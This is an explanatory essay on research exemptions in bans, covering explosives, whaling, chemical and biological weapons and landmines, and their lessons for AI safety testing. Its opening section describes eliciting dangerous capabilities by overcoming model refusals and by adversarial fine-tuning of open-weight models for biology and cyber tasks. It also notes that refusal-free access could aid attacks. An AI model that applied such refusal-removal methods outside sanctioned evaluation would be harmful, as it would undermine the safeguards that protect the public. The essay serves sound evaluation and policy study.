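# Research exemptions from bans on dangerous technology, and what they mean for AI safety testing

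## How a ban can exempt research

A research exemption lets scientists work with something that the law otherwise bans. Laws against dangerous drugs, weapons and germs usually contain one, because the people who develop treatments, detectors and safeguards need samples of what they are guarding against. The same need arises in artificial intelligence. To learn whether an AI model can do a banned thing, such as produce an illegal image or break into a computer network, a tester may have to make the model do it, so a successful test can cause what the ban is meant to prevent.

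### Why testers provoke the behaviour they fear

A dangerous-capability test checks whether an AI model can do something seriously harmful. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for running such tests on language models, distinguishes capability from realised harm, which also depends on the user's intent, the setting in which the model runs and any filter on its output. A model with no record of harm may still be capable of causing a great deal of it, so watching how ordinary customers use the model is not enough to rule out dangerous capabilities.

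Asking the model directly often fails too. Developers train most public models to refuse harmful requests, so a tester may learn only that the model refuses. Testers therefore turn to elicitation, which means using prompts, software tools or further training to find the most that a model can do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy, which lists all of these methods as ways to overcome refusals and avoid underestimating the model. The review gives that commitment half marks because the company had not shown that its own efforts would match those of a real attacker.

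OpenAI carried out extensive elicitation on gpt-oss, a model whose weights (the numbers that training produces) anyone can download. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes training the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, using tasks about creating biological threats and contests in which players hack into practice systems. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a malicious party could retrain a downloadable model, so a test of the unmodified version would miss much of the risk. Even after this training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that itself fell below the company's "High" danger level, and the result contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss. OpenAI did this to its own model under its own safety framework. If a statute had banned making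 a model with such abilities, the researchers would have had to attempt the offence to find out that gpt-oss was fairly safe to publish.

Lawmakers also cannot assume that gentler tests would be enough. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes elicitation as necessary for assessing some hazards and says that current tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that outside testers with too little access produce false negatives, failing to detect dangerous abilities that a model has. They also acknowledge that a malicious tester given a version of the model without refusals could use it to help with a cyberattack. They think safeguards can probably contain this risk, but because of it, letting researchers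 do what they like is not an adequate rule.

### One laboratory under three legal forms

Lawmakers can exempt research in three ways. A definitional exclusion is wording that leaves research outside the ban, so nobody has to apply for anything. A statutory defence is a ground on which a court acquits a person charged with the offence. A permit is permission that an authority gives in advance to a named person, place or project; statutes also call it a licence, a registration or an authorisation. British explosives law contains all three, and a university chemistry laboratory that wants to make and study a few grams of HMTD, a sensitive high explosive with no commercial use, could encounter each of them.

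A ban can exclude research from its scope, so that researchers don't need permission. Under the Explosives Regulations 2014, nobody may manufacture explosives without a licence, except for laboratory analysis, testing, demonstration or experimentation. To qualify, the laboratory must have no more than 100 grams in production at any time, and the product must not be for practical use or supply. Chemists decide for themselves, before they start, whether their work qualifies. They file nothing, and no official checks their reading of the rule. If the matter later reaches a court, the wording of the exclusion and the general law on exceptions determine who must prove that the batch qualified. Drafters can instead state who has the burden of proof. Under the same Regulations, a person who relies on one of the short time limits for storing explosives without a licence must prove that they kept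 to it.

The exclusion covers only making. A laboratory that wants to keep its HMTD still needs an explosives certificate from the local chief officer of police, who must issue it if satisfied that the applicant is a fit person. The certificate caps the quantity, specifies where the explosives may be kept, and may restrict the kinds of explosive and the purposes for which the holder acquires them. If the chemists want to make more than 100 grams at once, they also need a manufacturing licence, with conditions that fix the site and the maximum amount. The applicant has to satisfy an official before the work begins. Any later dispute is about whether the laboratory kept to the terms, which is easier to check than what a chemist intended. The permit system also has small exclusions of its own. The University of Manchester's staff guide, *Explosives and desensitised explosives*, mentions one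 for up to 5 grams of desensitised explosive (treated to make it less liable to go off) acquired for research at a university.

The defence matters only if the chemist is prosecuted. Suppose the police find the HMTD and suspect a bomb plot. Section 4 of the Explosive Substances Act 1883 carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. The prosecution must first prove circumstances that raise a reasonable suspicion that the chemist had no "lawful object", meaning a lawful purpose. The chemist must then prove, on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not), what the purpose was and that it was lawful. A jury decides whether the chemist has proved this, after the arrest and long after the experiment.

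In *R v Copeland* (2020), the UK Supreme Court considered how much the accused has to prove. A young man with no convictions had made at most about 10 grams of the explosive HMTD and kept some of it in a garden shed he used as a laboratory. He said he wanted to experiment and educate himself. The trial judge ruled that this could not amount to a defence, and the Court of Appeal agreed. The Supreme Court reversed them by three to two. Lord Sales, for the majority, said that a university chemistry teacher or someone in a commercial research laboratory, for example, could rely on research or experimentation as their object even without a precise plan for using the substance. Lord Lloyd-Jones and Lord Hamblen dissented, arguing that "personal experimentation" describes roughly what someone will do with an explosive but not why, and that a court cannot judge whether the use would be lawful without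 some detail of how the person means to carry it out.

The dissent identifies a weakness, since anyone can claim to be experimenting. But a stricter reading would hurt exploratory work, where people often cannot specify the next step in advance. The majority relied on the trial to sort honest claims from false ones. The prosecution can still argue that the accused had a second, unlawful purpose, or that the planned experiments posed such an obvious risk to other people that the purpose was not wholly lawful. When two men convicted before *Copeland* later sought permission to appeal, the Court of Appeal commented in *Flint & Anor, R v* on how difficult the defence may be to establish. A breach of the licensing rules does not by itself defeat the defence, so a chemist without a certificate could be acquitted under the 1883 Act and still face a lesser charge for lacking one.

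*Unrules* (Coglianese, Scheffler and Walters, 2021) divides the ways governments lift obligations into "carveouts", which drafters write into a rule for everyone who fits a category, and "dispensations", which officials grant case by case afterwards. A definitional exclusion is a carveout and a permit is a dispensation. The statutory defence fits neither label neatly, because Parliament wrote it for everybody but nobody knows whether it covers a particular chemist until a jury has heard the evidence. This uncertainty is a serious drawback for institutions, whose lawyers may not let staff begin work that relies on a defence they would have to argue at trial. Lawmakers can reduce the uncertainty by tying the defence to a permit, as in the UK's 2026 defence for authorised testers of AI image models.

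### Narrow research and narrow bans

Arguments about exemptions often confuse the definition of "research" with the definition of the banned thing. Narrowing the definition of "research" shrinks the exemption, so the ban catches more people, while narrowing the definition of the banned thing shrinks the ban itself, so fewer people need an exemption. If Parliament cut the ceiling on the laboratory exemption from 100 grams to 10, some chemists would have to apply for licences. If it redefined "explosive" to mean only military munitions, those chemists could work freely, but so could anyone else who wanted to make HMTD.

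Frederick Schauer, a philosopher of law quoted by Coglianese and colleagues, observed that drafters need not write an exception for something that a rule's wording already excludes. For example, a US environmental regulation forbids hospital staff to flush unused medicines down the drain, but only if the drugs count as "hazardous waste". Most drugs do not, and hospitals still flush them. This kind of exclusion can be easy to miss because the text contains no explicit exemption.

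The 1883 Act, by contrast, may cover too much. Its definition of an explosive substance includes the materials for making one and any apparatus that a person intends to use in causing an explosion. The ban is so wide that many innocent people have to rely on the words "lawful object" for protection, and a court that read those words strictly would expose ordinary laboratories to prosecution. How narrow a research exemption can safely be therefore depends on how much the ban covers.

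### Two ways to fail

An exemption fails if it becomes a loophole for the activity the ban is meant to stop, or if it is so tight that it stops useful research. Coglianese and colleagues give several American examples of loopholes. None involves research, but they show how loopholes arise. Medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to an approved device can skip the full approval process, and by 2011 only about 1% of devices went through it. Natural gas producers successfully lobbied for an exemption from drinking-water law for fluids used in hydraulic fracturing. Another loophole arose from carelessness. In 1973 the US Environmental Protection Agency exempted discharges from ships because it thought them unimportant, and ballast water then carried zebra mussels into the Great Lakes.

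It is harder to document that an exemption is too tight, because experiments that nobody runs leave no victims and few records. The European Union's AI Act, which prohibits some uses of AI and regulates others, has drawn complaints that its research exemptions are too loose and that they are too tight. *AI Act for the Working Programmer* (2024) describes the two main exclusions. One covers AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The other covers research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. The Act does not define "scientific research and development". *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds only that the Act contrasts it with "product-oriented" research, much as REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals, does.

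*Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could exploit the research exclusion by claiming it for commercially motivated work, hiring the scarce experts, waiting until competitors had left the market, and only then selling the product and accepting regulation. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) raises nearly the opposite concern, that researchers who publish a model alongside a scientific paper may lose the exclusion and become legally liable for normal academic practice. Both papers argue from the wording of a young statute and do not establish how often either problem occurs. Both could be right, because vague wording tends to favour those who can afford to argue about it, and a large company can usually do so more easily than a doctoral student.

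### Six questions for any exemption

A reader can compare exemptions from very different fields by asking the same questions about each: who grants permission, for what purposes and within what limits, whether it covers a person or a project, who inspects, and what happens after a breach.

It matters who grants an exemption because the power is large. In *The Permit Power Revisited*, Ruhl and Biber (2014) describe how a legislature can prohibit an activity and then let an agency authorise it at its discretion and on its own terms. Coglianese and colleagues found that American agencies face weaker procedural checks and less rigorous judicial review when they lift obligations than when they impose them. The risk is greatest when a permit is self-issued, meaning that the government or body granting it also benefits from the research, as in scientific whaling.

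A rule may include a purpose test, which exempts an act only if the person does it for a listed reason, such as medical research. A necessity test is stricter and exempts research only if it could not succeed without the banned thing. The outcome of an English case that the UK Supreme Court discussed in *Copeland* depended partly on necessity. A man had built a pipe bomb out of curiosity to see whether he could, and the judges noted that he could have learned just as much by filling it with sand. An exemption may also limit the amount, the place or the duration. The 100-gram ceiling, for example, replaced an 1875 exclusion for "a small quantity" of gunpowder, which left chemists unsure how much they could have.

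Permission for a person, such as the explosives certificate, rests on trust in that person across many experiments, while permission for a project requires someone to judge the experiment itself. Permits in general involve a similar choice. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in a later version of their article, contrast "specific" permits, which an agency tailors to one applicant after detailed study, with "general" permits, which cover a whole category of activity. General permits cost less to run but give the agency less chance to notice a bad project.

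Inspection and enforcement also depend on the legal form of the exemption. British licensing authorities keep a register of the explosives licences they grant, and health and safety inspectors have powers to seize explosives. A laboratory that relies only on the 100-gram exclusion has no manufacturing licence to register, so that register gives inspectors no reason to visit it. The *Explanatory Note* to the 2014 Regulations refers to rules for revoking permits and for appeals against certain decisions. Revocation lets an authority act against a careless permit holder without prosecuting. An exclusion involves no permit that could be revoked, and the ban applies to a chemist who makes 101 grams without a licence.

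## Scientific whaling: permits that governments issued to themselves

In December 1946 fifteen governments signed the *International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling*, which set up a commission to regulate an industry that had overhunted one species after another. Article VIII, the treaty's research exemption, allows a member government to give its own nationals a special permit to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The government sets the number of whales and any other conditions as it "thinks fit", and it can revoke the permit at any time. It must report each permit to the commission but does not need the commission's agreement. Whaling that satisfies Article VIII is exempt from the rest of the treaty.

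The article also requires permit holders to process the whales as far as practicable and to deal with the proceeds as their government directs. This avoids wasting the carcasses, but it also lets a research programme earn money from the whales it kills.

*Dissenting opinion of Judge Owada* (2014) recounts that a delegate in 1946 proposed requiring governments to consult the commission before issuing research permits, but the conference did not adopt the idea. In 1979 the commission added a milder requirement that governments show proposed permits to its Scientific Committee before issuing them. The committee consists mainly of scientists nominated by member states. It can comment on a permit but cannot refuse it, and when its members disagree, it generally avoids adopting the majority view.

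### How the exemption met the moratorium

In 1982 the commission voted to set all commercial catch limits at zero from the 1985–86 season. Japan objected, which exempted it from the ban under the treaty, but withdrew the objection in 1986 under American pressure. The moratorium took effect for Japan after the 1986–87 season, and the next season Japan began JARPA, an Antarctic research programme that operated under Article VIII permits. Over 18 years its ships killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales. The permits went to the Institute of Cetacean Research, a foundation that the Japanese government subsidised and supervised.

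Australia later argued that JARPA was commercial whaling in disguise. It cited a Japanese official who said in 1983 that the government aimed to keep whaling going "in some form or another", and a government study group that recommended scientific whaling a year later for the same reason. Japan replied that Australia had taken these statements out of context. The commission had justified the moratorium by the lack of good data on whale stocks and had promised to review it on the best scientific advice, so a country that wanted the ban lifted had a reason to collect data. Both accounts fit the timing. A government that wants to resume whaling may also need real research to make its case, so motive turned out to be a poor test of whether the permits were proper.

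In 2005 Japan replaced JARPA with JARPA II and raised the number of minke whales it planned to kill each year from 400 to 850, with a margin of 10% either way. It also added 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks a year. Japan did not wait for the Scientific Committee's final review of JARPA, due in December 2006. Of the committee's participants, 63 refused to assess the new plan until that review was finished, but they could not stop the plan. Australia sued Japan in 2010, and New Zealand intervened.

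### A ruling without a definition of science

The International Court of Justice's decision in *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014) depended on the words of Article VIII that limit the permits to whaling "for purposes of scientific research". Japan argued at first that the Court could ask only whether a government had acted arbitrarily, in bad faith or in a manifestly unreasonable way. The judges accepted that a government has discretion to refuse a permit or attach conditions to it, but held that whether the whaling is for research "cannot depend simply on that State's perception". They rejected both the narrow reading of the exemption that Australia and New Zealand asked for and the broad one suggested by Japan's appeal to the traditional freedom to hunt on the high seas.

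Australia offered a definition of scientific research with four parts, based mainly on the evidence of Marc Mangel, a mathematical biologist whom it called as an expert. Research, on this view, needs:

- defined and achievable objectives that contribute to knowledge important for conserving and managing whale stocks;
- appropriate methods, which include killing whales only if the objectives cannot be met any other way;
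- peer review;
- no harmful effect on whale stocks.

The Court adopted none of these as a condition. Experts on both sides agreed that research should start from particular questions but disagreed about how specific a hypothesis has to be. Peer review is common practice, but work can be scientific without it, and the treaty has its own review by the Scientific Committee. Everyone accepted that research must not harm stocks, and Australia did not claim that JARPA II would.

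The most important dispute was over the necessity test in the second criterion. Australia relied on resolutions in which the commission had urged members to avoid killing whales where other methods would work. The Court replied that Japan had not supported many of these resolutions, and that in those adopted by consensus the commission had asked governments only to consider non-lethal methods. New Zealand proposed an even tighter rule, limiting a permit to the lowest number of whales necessary for the research, but the Court did not adopt that either.

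The judges said that Australia's criteria described what one expert regarded as well-conceived science, and they saw no need to devise their own definition. Their decision is defensible, because a legal definition based on the qualities of good science would make every weak study an offence. But it also left future governments without a clear boundary. *Separate opinion of Judge Sebutinde* (2014) agrees in principle with the main result but says that the Court should have specified the criteria that guided it.

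The majority found it easier to say when killing is "for purposes of" research. They asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. This test is useful for judging self-issued permits because the government must explain the objective basis for its permit, and the research objectives must justify the programme by themselves, whatever officials' private motives. For example, a government may sell meat to pay for research, but it may not raise money by killing more whales than the research reasonably requires.

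### Measuring JARPA II against its own plan

The International Court of Justice accepted that JARPA II could "broadly be characterized" as scientific research. The programme's scientists collected and analysed data systematically to pursue four objectives: monitoring the Antarctic ecosystem, modelling competition between whale species, tracking changes in whale stock structure, and improving the rules for managing minke whales. The judges then compared those objectives with what Japan had planned and done.

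The judges did not object to killing whales as such, and both sides agreed that researchers cannot examine stomach contents or internal organs without doing so. But the judges found no sign that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales and rely more on methods such as biopsy darts, satellite tags and sighting surveys. When one judge asked what analysis Japan had done before deciding how many whales to kill, Japan cited two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement within the Scientific Committee. The other was an unpublished paper about the earlier programme, written in 2007, two years after JARPA II began. The paper described lethal methods as more desirable because they could recover the cost of research.

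The planned number of minke whales was harder to assess. Japan's researchers had used a standard statistical formula, which Australia did not dispute, to calculate how many whales they needed to detect a given change. The result depends heavily on the inputs. Suppose that 90% of mature females are pregnant at the start and the researchers want to detect a fall of 1.5% a year. They need 663 whales a year to detect it within six years but 87 a year if they can wait 12, so the shorter study kills about 4,000 whales in total and the longer one about 1,000. The size of the change matters too. Over six years, detecting a fall of 1% a year takes 1,617 whales annually, while detecting a fall of 2% takes 348.

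None of these choices is wrong in itself, and the Court said it could not judge which had scientific advantages. But Japan's plan gave almost no reasons for them, and they kept producing totals near 850. Australia argued that Japan had started with that figure and worked backwards. Lars Walløe, the Norwegian scientist whom Japan called as its expert, thought the number was of the right magnitude, but he conceded that Japanese scientists had not always explained their calculations clearly. He called the six-year period "arbitrary" and said funding seemed to have influenced the sample sizes, though he saw nothing wrong with that. The judges said the lack of explanation supported Australia's theory, but they did not find that Australia had proved it.

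The planned samples of the two larger species, fin and humpback whales, were too small. Japan said it needed these whales for its model of competition between species, which it also used to justify doubling the minke catch. Its own researchers calculated that they would need at least 131 whales of each species a year to detect a change in the age at which whales mature, one of the changes they were interested in, but the plan provided for only 50. The plan also used a 12-year period for these species and a six-year period for minkes, although Japan meant to review the whole programme every six years. Walløe described the fin whale proposal as "not very well conceived". Most fin whales in the region lived north of the research area, and Japan's ships could take only the smaller ones.

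The actual catches made the original targets harder to defend.

| Species | Annual target | What Japan caught |
|---|---|---|
| Antarctic minke | 850, plus or minus 10% | 853 in 2005–06; 505 in 2006–07; 551 in 2007–08; 170 in 2010–11; 103 in 2012–13; about 450 a year on average |
| Fin | 10 for the first two seasons, then 50 | 18 in total over the first seven seasons |
| Humpback | None for the first two seasons, then 50 | None |

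Japan had spared the humpbacks at the request of the commission's chair. It blamed the low minke catches on sabotage by anti-whaling activists and a fire on its main ship. The Court accepted that sabotage might have contributed, but noted that the minke catch had already dropped to 505 and 551 before the incidents Japan described. Australia attributed the fall to weaker demand for whale meat.

Whatever caused the shortfall, Japan never revised its objectives or its catch targets. It said that a smaller catch could still give useful results if the research took longer or was less accurate. That is statistically sound, but it raised the question of why Japan had insisted on the larger catch, and in effect it made the shortfall evidence that the targets had been too high. Japan also said that it could study fin and humpback whales without killing them, which undermined its claim that lethal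 research was necessary.

Other evidence also weakened Japan's case. By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales, but Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers from it. These used data from seven whales and two whales, and did not address the programme's objectives. The judges acknowledged that most results would come only after the planned research periods, but the first six-year phase had already ended. JARPA II had no end date. Japan said that monitoring an ecosystem requires continuous work, but the Court thought a timetable with intermediate targets would have been more appropriate. The judges also expected more cooperation with other institutes than Japan could show. Each of these points would be weak alone, since many honest projects publish late or run for decades. The judges gave them weight because Japan had already failed to justify its sample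 sizes.

The Court held, by twelve votes to four, that the permits fell outside Article VIII and that Japan had broken the moratorium. It ordered Japan to revoke the JARPA II permits and issue no more for that programme. The judges also held that the ban covers all whaling outside the research exemption, except subsistence whaling by aboriginal peoples. They therefore did not have to decide whether JARPA II was commercial, and a government whose permits fall outside the exemption cannot defend its whaling by arguing that it was not commercial.

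### The case against the judgment

Judges Owada, Abraham, Bennouna and Yusuf dissented. Owada argued that the treaty leaves the design of research mainly to the government that grants the permit. In his view, other members can challenge the science through the commission and its Scientific Committee, but a court should presume that a state acts in good faith unless conclusive evidence shows otherwise. He also rejected the distinction between scientific research and activities "for purposes of" scientific research as too artificial to apply to a real programme.

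Owada also complained that the judges were assessing the science while denying that they were. He wrote that the idea of an objectively reasonable decision came from a World Trade Organization dispute over hormones, where the appeal judges had used it to limit their own role. They would check whether coherent reasoning and respectable evidence supported a government's risk assessment, but would not carry out a new one. Near the end of the hearings, Japan had accepted the test in that sense, as a question of whether a reasonable state could regard the programme as scientific research. Owada thought the majority had used the same words to reassess the whole programme. Yusuf (2014), in *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Yusuf*, likewise objected that the "reasonableness" standard came from outside the treaty and that the Court's function did not include a scientific review of JARPA II.

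Owada has the stronger argument about the drafting, since the negotiators in 1946 did leave the decision with each government. His account of the alternative is less convincing, because a committee that can only comment, and that usually reports no majority view when it is split, cannot restrain a government determined to go ahead. The charge that the judges did their own science is only partly fair. Their most damaging findings came from comparing Japan's own figures with each other, such as 50 whales against 131, which takes little expertise. Their remarks on publications and cooperation came closer to judging the quality of the research.

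Some judges in the majority thought the ruling too lenient on procedure. The Court held by thirteen votes to three that Japan had complied with the duty to submit its plan for prior review. Bhandari, in *Separate Opinion of Judge Bhandari*, argued that Japan had complied in form but not in substance. On the Court's reading, the duty required little. Japan had submitted a plan containing the listed information, and it did not have to change anything in response to the comments.

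The Court judged the design against Japan's stated objectives, without assessing whether those objectives were important. One criticism, noted in a post on the legal site Völkerrechtsblog, is that this leaves states free to set their objectives as they like. A government that wants a large catch could choose a research question that needs many whales. It would still have to justify the accuracy it sought and consider other methods, but a careful drafter could do both.

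### A smaller quota, then withdrawal

Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic in the 2014–15 season. In November 2014 it proposed a replacement programme, NEWREP-A, under which it would kill up to 333 minke whales a year for 12 years and no fin or humpback whales. The new plan's end date and smaller quota addressed two of the Court's criticisms. The quota was about 60% below the old target, but about three times what Japan had actually caught in 2012–13.

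An expert panel convened by the commission's Scientific Committee reviewed the proposal in early 2015 and concluded that it did not demonstrate a need for lethal sampling. The full committee could not agree. Japan did some further analysis, issued the permits itself, as Article VIII allows, and killed 333 minke whales in the 2015–16 season.

By then, another lawsuit had become much harder. The Court had heard Australia's case because both countries had filed declarations accepting its jurisdiction in advance. In October 2015 Japan replaced its declaration with one that excluded disputes over research on, or the conservation, management or exploitation of, living resources of the sea. Australia could no longer use the same route to challenge NEWREP-A, and no court ever ruled on whether the programme met the 2014 test. It may have met it, because the panel's criticism was about necessity, which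 the judges had refused to make a legal requirement.

In December 2018, after the commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow some commercial whaling again, Japan announced that it would leave the treaty. Its withdrawal took effect on 30 June 2019. The next day Japanese whalers began hunting commercially in Japan's coastal waters and exclusive economic zone, and the government ended the Antarctic hunt.

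The judgment closed the loophole for JARPA II and made it harder to use in future. Governments now have reason to explain their catch numbers, and they cannot justify killing extra whales by the need for funds. But the government that wanted the whales still issued the permits, and Japan was able to redesign its programme, end the court's oversight and finally leave the treaty. Japan then hunted whales commercially outside the treaty, in a different ocean. This was better for Antarctic whales than another 12-year programme. It is uncertain how much the judgment contributed, since the hunt also faced activists at sea and, according to Australia, a shrinking market.

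A stricter exemption would have needed, from the start, either permit approval by someone other than the whaling government or a quantity limit fixed in the treaty, as in the later ban on chemical weapons. The commission cannot easily add either safeguard now. Its members can change catch limits by a three-quarters vote, but those limits are in a schedule to the treaty, and Article VIII exempts genuine research whaling from the schedule. Even a stricter article would have bound Japan only while it remained a member.

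## Chemical weapons and landmines: research limited by quantity

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, limits how much banned material a country may have for research, and international inspectors check the larger sites. The Mine Ban Treaty, signed the same year, sets no numerical limit. Its members may keep antipersonnel mines (mines that go off when a person steps on them or touches a tripwire) for training and research, up to "the minimum number absolutely necessary", and each government reports its own total.

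### Four purposes and a one-tonne ceiling

The chemical treaty defines chemical weapons by their intended purpose because some toxic chemicals also have peaceful uses. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, for example, but water companies use it to make drinking water safe. The definition excludes toxic chemicals intended for "purposes not prohibited", as long as their types and quantities fit those purposes. In the treaty text published by NACWC, India's national authority for the convention, these purposes include industrial, agricultural, research, medical and pharmaceutical work, protection against chemical weapons, and military activities unrelated to using them.

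The *Chemical Weapons Convention* limits how much of the most dangerous chemicals a country may have. Its Schedule 1 lists chemicals that armies have made, or could make, into weapons and that have few other uses. Under the convention's Verification Annex, a country may have these chemicals only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and only in the types and amounts that those purposes justify. It may never hold more than one tonne in total or acquire more than one tonne in a year. A tonne is far more than most scientists could use, but it would make only a small arsenal. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients after it joined the convention in 2013.

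A country that makes Schedule 1 chemicals must normally do so at what the treaty calls a "single small-scale facility". Part VI of the annex, which NACWC also reproduces, allows exceptions for smaller amounts.

| Where production takes place | Purposes | Limit | Government approval | Declaration and inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single small-scale facility | All four | The country's one-tonne ceiling | Yes | Yes |
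| One other facility for protective work | Protective | 10 kg a year | Yes | Yes |
| Other facilities making more than 100 g a year | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | 10 kg a year each | Yes | Yes |
| Small laboratories | Research, medical, pharmaceutical | Less than 100 g a year each | The treaty does not require it | No |

Each country must declare to the OPCW every site in the table except the small laboratory, with yearly figures for what each site made and plans to make. Inspectors visit the declared sites to check these figures. At all of them except the single small-scale facility, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted the chemicals to another use.

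The small laboratories are the weak point, at least in principle. A hundred grams of a nerve agent could kill many people, and the treaty does not limit how many laboratories a country may have in this tier. Their output counts towards the country's one-tonne limit, but they declare nothing, so the OPCW has no routine way to calculate the total. The drafters accepted this because they were mainly worried about armies, which need tonnes, and because inspecting every university chemistry department would have been expensive and found little.

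The small-laboratory tier also excludes protective work, so whether a laboratory escapes inspection depends on its purpose as well as the amount it makes. Suppose a university team wants to make a few grams of a nerve agent to test an antidote. If this counts as medical research, the team can do it in its own laboratory without any international declaration. If it counts as protective research, because the antidote is for soldiers, the agent has to be made at one of the two sites approved for protective work. Antidote research could plausibly count as either. The drafters presumably treated protective work more strictly because it is the closest to weapons development. For example, to test a mask, an army has to learn how the agent behaves in an attack.

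The limits have sometimes been too strict. A government that sends a Schedule 1 chemical to another member must notify the OPCW 30 days ahead. Saxitoxin, a shellfish poison, is on the list, but laboratories also use tiny amounts to check whether seafood is safe to eat. Members therefore added a paragraph to the annex, effective from 31 October 1999. It allows a government to send up to 5 milligrams of saxitoxin for medical or diagnostic purposes as soon as it gives notice. Writing the rule in figures let members loosen it for one substance by a precise amount, without reopening the question of what counts as research.

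### From the treaty to a laboratory bench

The treaty binds governments, so each needs its own law to bind chemists. Kiribati, a Pacific island state, has a short one, published on PacLII, an online library of Pacific law. Under it, anyone who intentionally or recklessly produces, acquires, keeps or uses a Schedule 1 chemical without the consent of a government official, the Secretary, can be imprisoned for a year or fined up to $100,000. The Secretary must follow the guidance of Part VI when deciding whether to consent, so the treaty's purposes and limits become the criteria for a domestic permit.

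The offence has no minimum quantity, so the team with a few grams for its antidote would still have to ask the Secretary first, even though the OPCW would never hear about it. National law can thus cover the small quantities that the treaty leaves alone. The UK's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 similarly requires a licence for Schedule 1 chemicals, even for permitted purposes. Australia's *Chemical Weapons (Prohibition) Act* (1994) sets up a larger apparatus, with a Controller of Permits and Notifications, a register of permits and national inspectors, and has separate provisions for OPCW inspectors.

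Defence ministries do much of the protective research, and their own governments approve the sites, just as Japan licensed its own whalers. But a government that approves a chemical laboratory cannot set the quantity of chemicals it may hold as it "thinks fit", and foreign inspectors can compare the laboratory's stock with a limit that the government did not choose.

### Chemicals that nobody listed or declared

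A quantity limit applies only to listed items. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter with a nerve agent from the Novichok group. The British government blamed Russia, which denied it. Schedule 1 of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not then include Novichoks, so the one-tonne ceiling and the duty to declare Schedule 1 production did not apply to them. The convention's members added them in November 2019, and the change took effect in June 2020.

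The attack was still illegal, because the treaty's general definition covers any toxic chemical intended as a weapon. If the treaty had contained only a list of chemicals and quantity limits, it would not have covered each new compound until members added it.

Syria is a more serious problem for quantity limits. It joined the treaty, declared its stocks and let an international mission remove them. In April 2017 an attack with the nerve agent sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Inspectors can check a declared laboratory against its declared figures quite well, but a lower limit would not have made it easier to find a stock that a government had left out of its declaration.

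### Germs and the test of "peaceful purposes"

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, sets no numerical limits on quantities and has no inspectors. Members may not develop, make or keep germs or toxins of types and in quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Vaccine makers need to grow dangerous germs, sometimes in bulk, and this wording allows it. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union, one of the treaty's main sponsors, had a veto.

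The Soviet Union greatly expanded its biological weapons programme at about the time it joined the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that officially made vaccines and other medical products. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments were suspicious but had no right to inspect. They learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the programme had continued in breach of the convention.

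The exemption was only partly to blame. Nobody could have justified the Soviet programme as peaceful, and the Soviet government lied about what it was instead of trying to justify it. But the purpose test made lying easier, because a factory that can make vaccines can often make weapons too, and outsiders had no declared figures to compare its output with. Inspection would probably have helped more than a limit on quantities. Members spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose commercial secrets.

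A limit by weight would also have worked poorly for biology, because germs reproduce. A laboratory that keeps to a very small limit today could exceed it within days, whereas a chemist who uses up 100 grams of a Schedule 1 chemical has to make or obtain more. This is one reason later rules on dangerous pathogens focus on which organisms a laboratory has and what it does with them.

### "The minimum number absolutely necessary"

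Article 3 of the Mine Ban Treaty lets members keep antipersonnel mines to develop techniques for detecting, clearing and destroying mines, and to train people in those techniques, but not to research better mines. The negotiators chose not to fix the number that members could keep, though they could easily have done so, because mines do not multiply and anyone with access to the store can count them. In the treaty's early years, many members said they understood the permitted number to be in the hundreds or thousands, not the tens of thousands, but they did not write this into the text.

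The most recent detailed figures come from ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by a coalition of campaign groups, which relies mainly on governments' own reports. Sixty-two members kept mines for training and research. Twenty-four of them had more than 1,000 each and 96,709 in all, and the other 38 had 13,453, for a total of about 110,000. A further 100 members kept none, including 45 that had once had a stockpile or a training stock and had evidently decided that no mines were absolutely necessary.

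The holdings have little to do with how many mines a country uses up.

| Country | First declared | Latest declared | Used up in 2024 | Given up earlier as more than needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 16,500 | 15,509 | 82 | None |
| Bangladesh | 15,000 | 12,050 | 0 (last use 2013) | None |
| Sri Lanka | 21,153 | 6,121 | 2,304 | None |
| Türkiye | 16,000 | 5,719 | 0 (last use 2023) | 5,159 |
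| Bulgaria | 10,466 | 3,416 | 21 | 6,446 |
| Yemen | 4,000 | 3,760 | 0 (last use 2008) | None |
| Djibouti | 2,996 | 2,996 (in 2004) | Not reported | None |
| Cambodia | 2,035 | 1,056 | 408 | None |

Sri Lanka and Cambodia, which both have minefields to clear, accounted for almost nine-tenths of the 3,072 mines that the 24 large holders used up in 2024. The other 22 used 360 of the nearly 90,000 they held. At their 2024 rates, Sri Lanka would run out in less than three years and Finland in about 189. Seven of the large holders reported using none that year, and six did not report.

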